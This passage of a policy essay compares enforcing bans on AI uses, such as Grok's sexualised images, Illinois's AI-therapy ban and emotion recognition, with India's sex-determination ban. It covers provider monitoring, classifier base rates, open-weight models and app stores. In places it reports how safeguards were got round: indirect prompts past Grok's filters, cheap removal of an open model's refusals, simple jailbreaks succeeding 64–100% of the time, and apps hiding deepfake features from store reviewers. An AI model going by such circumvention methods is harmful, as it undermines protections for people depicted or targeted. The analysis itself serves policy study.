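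The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (SpaceDaily). *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that the total may be too high, because the researchers did not look at the requests and could not tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it. The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok made between 31 December and 8 January were sexualised. The two estimates are not far apart per day, at about 270,000 sexualised images for the Center and 200,000 for the Times.

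On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

By 13 and 14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent. This happened by the time of the announcement, so probably either X had switched on some filters earlier or limiting the tool to paying users had changed who was asking and for what. The total number of images probably fell too, because verified users had made 22 per cent of them before the paywall and made virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users kept making images at the same rate, then for every 100 images before the paywall there were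 22 after it, and the number showing minimal attire fell from about 50 to two. That overstates the drop if many free users paid to continue, but even a much smaller drop would be large.

A company that controlled the servers cut a forbidden use on its own platform within about two weeks, while Indian officials have spent three decades enforcing the sex-determination ban clinic by clinic. But the measurements cover only X.

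The restriction announced on 14 January did not cover Grok's own website and app. A day later both were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people, according to Futurism's timeline. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* describes these images as far more explicit than the ones on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people it suspected were minors, which it passed to French regulators.

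Researchers told the magazine Wired that by June xAI's filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules, which is fairly good evidence that the filters worked. Other users got around them by describing a scene indirectly instead of using explicit words, IBTimes UK reports. Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)).

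Governments reacted quickly, at least at first. Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok, a ban on the tool itself that also covered its lawful uses (*Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*). In Britain, where making or sharing such images was already illegal, the regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation from X and xAI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a formal investigation in January. The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

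On 3 December 2026 that investigation was still open. Suzanne Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item" (Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users a month.

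The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted the company's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)). But that fine was for earlier breaches, in a case the Commission had opened in December 2023. If the Grok case takes as long, a decision may be a year away. The company changed its product in January 2026 because of public outrage and the threat of legal trouble, before any regulator had reached a decision.

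Victims also went to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over images that Grok had made of her. The company countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. Victims who asked Grok itself to delete their pictures may have accepted those terms, including an obligation to sue in a court of the company's choosing. Terms that were supposed to restrain users thus gave xAI a defence against the people those users had harmed. The lawsuits could still be expensive. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

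Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing the old rules. The MEP McNamara told Euronews (2026) that the earlier mixture of laws had left "a big lack of legal certainty". Vergnolle has a point about X, because the Digital Services Act already applied to it and a new prohibition does not make the Commission decide faster. McNamara has a point about small nudification apps, which are not very large platforms and which no EU law specifically prohibited. The ban also applies to the maker of a tool before anyone has posted an image.

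However, the new Article 5 would not have covered much of what shocked people on X in January, because a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini does not show her intimate parts. It does clearly cover the nudes from Grok's website. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the amended law also makes scrutiny start with the platform's own risk assessment. X's assessments left Grok out, although the AI Office can still investigate independently.

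### Who wants it, and who will complain?

The sexual-image bans and the Illinois therapy ban seem likely to fare very differently, and India's experience helps explain why. The Indian ban was hard to enforce because demand was strong, there was no complainant, a scan looks the same whatever its purpose, and there was another clinic nearby. Nobody has measured these features for uses of AI, so the entries below are rough judgements.

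| Use | How strong is demand? | Will someone harmed complain? | Does the request alone reveal the use? | Is a substitute at hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex determination in India | Strong | Almost never | No | Another clinic |
| Sexual images of real people | Wide, often casual | Yes, if the victim finds out | Usually | Other apps |
| AI therapy | Strong | Rarely | Sometimes | Any general chatbot |
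| Emotion recognition at work | Modest | Yes, if staff find out | No | The manager's own judgement |
| Social scoring | Modest | Sometimes | Sometimes | Ordinary software |

AI-generated sexual images of real people are the most favourable case for a ban, because the person depicted is alive, usually angry and able to take the evidence to a regulator, a journalist or a court. The victims also include legislators. The European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members in October that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of them, mainly women (The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026)). That may help explain why the EU adopted a ban about six months after the Grok scandal, while India passed its Act twenty years after the first tests.

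A complaint still depends on the victim knowing that the image exists. Grok's images on X appeared as replies to the women's own posts, where the women could see them. A victim won't know to complain about an image that someone makes on a private website and never shares.

A request to undress a clothed woman in a photograph has few innocent explanations, so a provider can infer a good deal from it. The main thing the provider cannot tell is whether the woman consented, since she might be the user. The EU's regulation therefore requires systems intended for such material to collect proof of consent from the person depicted.

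Demand was enormous when the tool was free and took a single reply to use, but much of it may have been casual. The number of images on X fell sharply once users had to pay and faced filters. Some of the demand moved to Grok's website and other apps, and nobody has measured how much, but many of the men who typed a request as a joke presumably did not look for another tool. By contrast, an Indian couple who want a son may travel to another state and pay tens of thousands of rupees. Even a ban that some people get around can prevent a large share of casual use, but it will prevent much less of a use that people have planned for months.

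AI therapy is closer to the Indian case. The user wants the conversation and the company supplies it, so neither has any reason to report it to the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation. But the person at risk is the user, and the user or their family can complain later about bad advice, whereas a fetus cannot report a scan. Therapists also have a reason to report violations. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members lose clients to unlicensed competitors, praised the law. India's medical associations had the opposite interest because their own members faced prosecution.

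Banned uses are harder to detect in conversations than in images. "I haven't slept properly since my divorce" could begin a course of therapy, a chat with a sympathetic listener or a scene in a novel. A provider could look for certain patterns, but how well providers can recognise a use from a conversation is a separate question. The Illinois law avoids the problem by targeting companies that offer therapy to the public. The Indian Act similarly bans advertising, which is easier to prove than what happened during a scan.

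The drawback of that choice is that a person in Illinois who can no longer open Ash can describe the same troubles to a general chatbot whose maker has never called it a therapist. Whether people are safer as a result depends on which system handles a crisis better, and the law does not require anyone to find out. A ban on AI therapy may therefore protect people more from misleading claims than from therapy-like conversations with AI.

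Emotion recognition at work has an identifiable victim, but the request contains almost no evidence of a violation, because the model cannot distinguish an employee's face from that of the user's sister. The ban will mostly work through employers' fear of a fine and complaints from staff who find out. Workers who never learn that a manager ran a recording of a meeting through a chatbot cannot report it.

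## Does control of access make a ban on an AI use easier to enforce?

India's record may understate how well a ban could be enforced on uses of AI models that run on their makers' servers. Indian officials had to supervise about 50,000 registered users of ultrasound, and nobody recorded what a doctor told the parents. A hosted model has one operator, which receives every request and can refuse it, close the account that sent it, or change the model for all users at once.

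Providers use these powers on a much larger scale than health departments do. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Officials in Gujarat sealed 974 ultrasound machines in two years, Gujarat Samachar reported, while Anthropic closed that many accounts about every 22 minutes on average.

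Losing an account is a much lighter penalty than losing a machine, though. Like the Indian case totals, the 11.4 million figure measures what the enforcer did, not how many forbidden uses occurred. It also includes people banned for signing up from places Anthropic does not serve or for breaking its terms of service in other ways. The total rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), to 1.45 million in the second half, as Anthropic reported in January, and then increased nearly eightfold. More customers, more misuse, better detection or a sweep of accounts from unsupported countries could each have contributed to that last increase.

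### What happens to a forbidden request

A provider can stop a forbidden use at several points between sign-up and a report to the police. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a case that involved most of them, in which operators used a group of ChatGPT accounts to write social media posts for a covert propaganda campaign. The operators posed online as ordinary Americans and probably worked for a private Chinese company that served provincial governments.

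A provider can first check who is using an account. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but the operators used VPNs, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. A stricter provider could verify identities. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, which resembles India's rule that dealers may sell scanners only to registered buyers. Providers can also restrict access by age. OpenAI (2025) says it has been building a system that predicts whether a user is under 18 and moves those it classifies as minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT.

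Developers also train the model to refuse some requests. When the operators asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, ChatGPT declined to write personal attacks on him. It did write short comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. It partly refused a second group of accounts that asked for a system to monitor critics on social media, giving about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

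An AI provider can change its model's answers for all users at once. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and the company expected to begin within weeks (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). India has no equivalent way to enforce its ban. Parliament can forbid every doctor to reveal the sex of a fetus, but each doctor decides, patient by patient, whether to obey.

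Separate software checks what users type and upload for violations. The simplest method, hash matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A classifier estimates from the content itself whether something breaks a rule. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching known files and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. Only 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking, which software has to detect from the meaning of a conversation. The difference may partly reflect how often people do each of these things on Claude, but it fits the pattern in India, where prosecutors did best with the offences that were simplest to prove.

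OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the same six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several reports can concern the same user or the same image, so the difference does not show that ChatGPT has eight times as many offenders. In November the company released a detection tool and guidance for developers (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

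Staff then examine what the software has flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for closer investigation. In the propaganda case, the most revealing evidence was the operators' own work reports, which they had asked ChatGPT to polish. The reports were written for their bosses and described how they kept fake accounts alive and avoided detection. Indian inspectors also rely on paperwork, but a doctor fills in Form F knowing that an inspector may read it, so the form is weak evidence of what happened during the examination.

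If the reviewers find a serious violation, the company closes the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn users that they may lose access for breaking or getting round the rules, and OpenAI also tries to close the person's other accounts and block new ones. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against its bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of them, about one in ten. Fewer than 4 per cent of banned users appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts in error. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it could easily be above 42,000.

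Reports to the police are the rarest step. OpenAI's policy is to make a report when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. According to Rijo, OpenAI made more than 200 reports in the third quarter of 2026 but did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to an arrest or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

Determined users can get round any of these safeguards some of the time.

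### Seeing every request is not the same as noticing

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered telling the police but decided not to. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after she had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

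The software and the account ban had both worked, but the user returned to the same provider under a new account. An operator's control over access is limited by its ability to recognise people it has already turned away. An Indian couple whose doctor refuses to tell them the sex of the fetus must at least find another doctor.

Operators also miss things that outsiders notice. In 2026 OpenAI shut down a scam business in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Every request had passed through OpenAI's servers, but a message to a lonely stranger is hard to recognize as fraud without seeing where the money goes.

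OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages of the work. Each company then sees only part of the work, and that part may look ordinary. The government faced this problem in Amritsar in 1982, when the hospital carried out the sex test but not the abortion. AI companies can at least pass information to one another, as WhatsApp did. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in about 20 months (OpenAI, 2025), but nobody knows how many were operating, so the share it disrupted is unknown.

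### The same request from two people

The propaganda group asked for a comic strip about rising power prices, based on a real article in a regional newspaper, and for comments arguing that households were paying for AI. A student or a local campaigner might ask for the same things. OpenAI objected to the group's false identities and hidden sponsor, which can't be seen in the comic strip itself.

OpenAI concedes that the line between harmless and harmful uses "can be subtle". A message may seem innocent until the rest of a long conversation shows its purpose, and a reviewer who reads the whole conversation has more evidence than a search engine would get from the word lists that Indian officials proposed. But whether a use is forbidden often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether someone consented. Of the four features that made India's ban hard to enforce, control of access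 helps most with the shortage of complaints, because the company can look for violations without waiting for a complaint. It helps much less with lawful and unlawful uses that look the same.

A ban is harder to enforce when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose users send a hosted model 100 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is for a forbidden use, and the provider's software catches 95 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. The software would flag 9,500 forbidden requests and about 100,000 lawful ones.

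| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Lawful requests | 99,990 | 99,890,010 | 99,990,000 |

The software catches nearly every offender, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Lawful requests so outnumber forbidden ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the flags. Statisticians call the 1 in 10,000 a base rate, and people often ignore it when judging a test for something rare.

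The assumed false alarm rate is not unreasonably high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters for Claude, found that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. In the example, a false alarm rate of 0.38% would produce about 380,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

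Human review helps, but it takes time and reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each of the 109,490 flagged requests, the review takes more than 9,000 hours. If reviewers confirm 95 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false alarms, the provider acts against about 9,000 offending requests and 5,000 innocent ones.

A cheaper improvement is to judge accounts by more than one request, as Anderljung and Hazell recommend. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 10 million accounts that send ten each, and that 1,000 of these accounts send only forbidden requests. If the provider acts only on accounts that the software flags at least twice, it catches nearly all 1,000 offenders. An innocent user has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of two false alarms in ten requests, so the provider also acts on about 450 innocent accounts. More than two-thirds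 of the accounts it acts on are therefore guilty, whereas fewer than one in ten of the individual requests flagged were forbidden.

That calculation assumes that false alarms are random, which is too optimistic. A crime novelist or a nurse who studies poisonings will repeatedly set off the same filter and look like a persistent offender. The method also fails against someone who makes one forbidden request and leaves, or who spreads requests over many accounts.

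Grok's case was much easier because the unwanted use was common, with about half of the chatbot's images on X showing people in minimal attire. If 1 request in 10 is forbidden, the same software produces 9.5 million correct flags and 90,000 false ones. The operator of a hosted model can therefore suppress a blatant, common misuse with few mistakes, but has much more trouble with a rare one that resembles ordinary work.

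### The seller as inspector

An Indian clinic earns money from illegal tests and also writes the records inspectors use to judge it. An AI provider also sells the service and decides how hard to look for misuse. It has less to gain from a single violation, because one forbidden conversation earns it almost nothing, while a doctor could collect thousands of rupees for one test. The provider's conflict of interest arises over whole features, when loose restrictions that permit abuse also attract customers.

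xAI shows how far that can go. In the summer of 2025 the company introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, Euronews reports, months before Grok began undressing women on X. X's first response in January was to limit image generation to paying subscribers, which AI Forensics described as monetising the restriction instead of removing the capability. Two other image tools took a stricter line from the start. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before it makes a picture, and Google's Nano Banana forbids sexually explicit content. The Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, noted in CIR's *Grok’d* that people had abused both far less visibly. Part of the difference is surely that Grok posted its results in public, where researchers could count them, but its operator also had the same technical options as its rivals and chose not to use them.

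Legal pressure can change these incentives. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to tell the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge user's chats, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). Victims' lawyers allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. Claims like these give a company a strong reason to report more people to the police, and a mistaken report mainly harms the user.

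Rijo describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI reported the conversations to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held him for 54 days. If the accusation is true, the report may have saved a child's life. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the objection is serious, because a court cannot tell a threat from dark role-play by reading half of the conversation.

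The same pressure affects which users companies refuse. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new limits on practical weapons information for teenagers apply even when a question "appears harmless". A 17-year-old who goes hunting with a parent gets a worse answer, and so does any adult whom the age-prediction system mistakes for a minor. OpenAI has not committed to publishing how often that happens.

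Companies also choose which misuse to publicise, so their case studies cover only the misuse they found and wanted to describe. OpenAI's June 2026 propaganda report concerned posts against data centres, American technology policy and OpenAI itself, in a debate where the company has a large commercial stake. The evidence of deception looks solid, and OpenAI conceded that the posts had little effect.

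### What an outside inspector could check

An AI provider holds far better records than an Indian clinic, but a regulator may find them harder to obtain. OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

Most published figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to including how many accounts it bans or how many chats it ends automatically. The EU's Digital Services Act requires somewhat more. Under it, Anthropic must fill in standard templates about how it moderates some features of Claude (Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026)). The shared format lets a regulator compare companies, although each company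 still does its own counting.

Regulators could learn more by testing AI systems. The equivalent of an Indian decoy operation requires only an account and a list of forbidden requests, and anyone can repeat it after each update. Journalists already run such tests. After X announced that it had blocked Grok from undressing people in images in countries where that is illegal, including Britain, The Verge found that free accounts there could still do it, according to TechSpot. Ofcom, the British regulator, kept its investigation open.

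Tests of this kind show which requests a model answers, but not how many real users have made them. To estimate that, an auditor would need to read a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag. In the earlier example, the software misses 500 forbidden requests among nearly 100 million lawful ones, or about 1 in 200,000. An auditor who read 10,000 unflagged requests would most likely find none, even if the software missed five times as many. Outsiders would therefore find it very hard to confirm a provider's statement that it catches 95 per cent of a rare misuse. Auditors would have to combine tests, complaints from victims and closer study of the users most likely to offend.

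Anderljung and Hazell observe that detection works best when its details stay secret, since drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there. This is a good reason to withhold a filter's exact rules from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

### What lawful users pay

Monitoring does harm even when it makes no mistakes. An Indian doctor's nod leaves no trace, which frustrates inspectors but also protects patients, whereas a conversation with a hosted model leaves a record that a government can request. OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Of the 2025 requests, 75 sought the content of conversations, and the company complied with 62 of those. The numbers are small for a service with so many users, but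 they are rising quickly, and people tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and worst thoughts. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, October 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. Someone frightened by their own thoughts might reasonably decide that it is safer to tell nobody.

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh such costs against the harm a restriction prevents. Their Misuse-Use Tradeoff multiplies four ratios:

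tradeoff = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (harm of a misuse ÷ value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a wrongly caught use)

A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents harm greater than the value it destroys. In the example, the first ratio is 1 in 10,000 and the third is 95 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent, or 950. Their product is 0.095. If a refusal affects both kinds of user equally, the filter is worthwhile only when an average misuse does more than about ten times as much harm as an average lawful request does good. At the false alarm rate measured for Claude's filters, the threshold would be about 40 times.

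Many forbidden uses easily pass that test. Helping to plan a shooting is thousands of times worse than refusing a homework question, especially if the student can rephrase it. The balance is much less favourable for a ban like Illinois's on AI therapy. A filter that tried to stop every conversation resembling therapy would refuse many people who only wanted to talk about a bad week, to prevent a harm that is usually moderate and sometimes absent.

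The last ratio depends on what the provider does after a flag. A wrongly refused user loses one answer, while a wrongly banned user loses the whole service and perhaps months of saved work. If a ban is a hundred times as bad for an innocent user as a refusal, and stops no more offenders because they can open new accounts, the harm threshold rises from about ten times to about a thousand. A mistaken report to the police does even more harm. So a provider can reasonably refuse on weak evidence, but should ban only on strong evidence and call the police only after a person has read the whole conversation. India's Act does nearly the reverse, since a single incomplete form can lead officials to seal a machine and prosecutors to seek a prison sentence.

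In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image requests to produce many more false alarms than correct ones. That still seems right for rare uses, even with much better software than they had seen, as the base-rate example suggests. Later evidence is more encouraging for cases where a few people cause much of the harm. The Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abusive Grok images it studied, and it obtained at least partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. Acting against those accounts would have prevented a good deal of abuse with almost no effect on other users. An Indian health officer would have to send decoys to one clinic after another to find the busiest illegal ones in a district, while an AI company can look for the worst offenders in its own logs.

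## What happens when the model runs outside its maker's control?

A provider can pick out its worst offenders only because users send their requests to its servers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model sends the maker nothing, so the maker has no logs to search or account to close. It also cannot recall the files, and any later fixes reach only the people who choose to install them.

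The safeguards are also easier to remove. A person who runs the model at home can leave out the provider's filters, and undoing the model's trained refusals takes only a little more work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another US House committee, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Many users would not need to do that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the same model, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so they have an interest in the contrast.

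### A scanner and a file

A downloaded model, like the portable scanner in the Rajasthan van, works without its maker. The hardware prices are also similar. A basic scanner costs about 200,000 rupees, or 2,000 dollars, and the best gaming graphics card, which can run a fairly strong model, sells for under 2,500 dollars.

But a scanner is a physical object. The illegal seller in Jaipur had to bring one by train, and when officials seized it, the trade had one fewer machine. Deleting a model from one computer leaves every other copy working, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Decoy customers can also expose the owner of an illegal scanner, but police can't use them to catch a man who makes a sexual image of a colleague on his own computer, because he has no customers.

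A large model's size helps enforcers because the hardware to run it is expensive. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, they need 1.4 trillion bytes of memory. The best gaming card holds 32 billion bytes, so just loading the model would take 44 cards, which would cost about 110,000 dollars.

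Most people who want a model that large therefore rent it from a hosting company, which runs open-weight models on its own servers. One such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The hosting company could log and refuse users' requests, but it is not the company that made the model.

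### How far behind are the downloadable models?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the gap with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

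Other measures show a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Its researchers put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Part of the difference is timing, because the lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

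Benchmarks probably also overstate how capable the open models are. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models that people use. Eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Together, the eight handled more text than the two closed models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent closed ones, with half using both.

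American companies are among the users. In November the Republican chairs of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on three of them: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. In a letter that April, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted Airbnb as saying it had chosen Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

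Garbarino and Moolenaar worry about dependence on China rather than forbidden uses, but they describe the same difficulty. Congress paid 5 billion dollars to remove Huawei's equipment from American networks, and inspectors could at least find that equipment. A model is harder to trace because anyone can rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The chairs want companies to keep a list of the AI components in their products, and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. India's register of scanners works on the same principle as such a list and has the same weakness, since most people who register intend to obey.

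Airbnb's case also shows that a company other than the maker can still control access to a downloaded model. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on the servers of a US-based provider, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and one of them handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. Alibaba cannot switch that version off, but the US provider presumably could.

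### Who can still refuse?

Hosting companies have nearly the same powers as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the main limit on them is competition. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can rent the same model from another, just as an Indian couple can try the clinic in the next town. There seems to be no public count of how many customers these hosts refuse, so outsiders can't judge how hard they look for banned uses.

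Download sites can delete a model, and payment firms can press them to do it. In May 2025, under such pressure, Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models built to imitate real people. It also lost its card processor that month over sexual content. By July users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the news outlet 404 Media reported. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million public models, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, far more than its staff could examine one by one.

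App stores are the most thoroughly tested point of control. Many people who want to undress someone in a photograph cannot install an image model themselves, so they use a "nudify" app. Apple and Google forbid such apps. On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight of them and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Two days later Apple had taken down several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026).

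That October the Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group, set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. The accounts had access to 135 such apps, and parental controls did not affect whether they could download them (Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026)). Apps that the stores removed kept working on phones that already had them.

EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the group's total includes apps that only add a bikini or lingerie. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, or about 41 million each on average, which suggests that many are popular photo editors that most people install for other reasons. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, counts Grok as a nudify app and wants both stores to act. Removing an app like Grok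 would ban the whole tool, including its other uses.

*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November researchers uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as innocent tools and showed their deepfake features only after installation. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). Like an Indian inspector reading a perfect Form F, the app store reviewers approved what the developers chose to show them.

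The stores also handle payments inside many of these apps, and the 135 apps had earned 3.9 billion dollars. Sherman describes that sum as Apple's and Google's revenue, but the Tech Transparency Project reports it as the apps' revenue, from which the stores would take only a commission. Either way, the stores earn money from apps they are supposed to police, as X did from Grok.

Licences are the weakest of these controls. A maker can publish weights on condition that nobody uses them for certain purposes, and Epoch lists Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use. But under the standard definition of open source, which Mozilla reprints, a licence cannot discriminate against "fields of endeavor", so it cannot forbid particular purposes. Epoch lists most of the leading Chinese models from early 2026 as unrestricted.

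Even a strict licence helps only if the maker knows who broke it and wants to sue. A maker may be able to collect money from a large company this way. The House chairs note that new Chinese licences require some big commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a company the size of Airbnb would find it hard to hide its use of a model. There seems to be no public case of a maker enforcing a licence against an anonymous person who used a model to abuse somebody.

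The user is still liable wherever the model runs. Employers who use AI to infer their employees' emotions break the EU's AI Act whether they run the model on an office computer or use ChatGPT. The US Take It Down Act likewise covers the publication of an intimate image regardless of what software made it, and American authorities have already seized web domains under it. But enforcing either law depends on someone discovering the violation, and when the model runs on the user's own machine, there is no provider to notice it.

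### What already runs at home

Most of the uses that legislators have banned do not need a strong model. Hundreds of small developers already sell undressing tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could in theory read a colleague's face, dates from 2024. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, so a model comparable to GPT-4o should run on a home computer by now. A chatbot that listens to someone's troubles or ranks tenants by their social media posts should too.

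Models built for a narrow task can be even smaller. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves by pointing a phone at them. The model runs on the phone, so they don't need a signal. Identifying a fetus's sex from a clear ultrasound image is the same kind of task. If someone trains a model to do it, Indian officials will have no company to contact.

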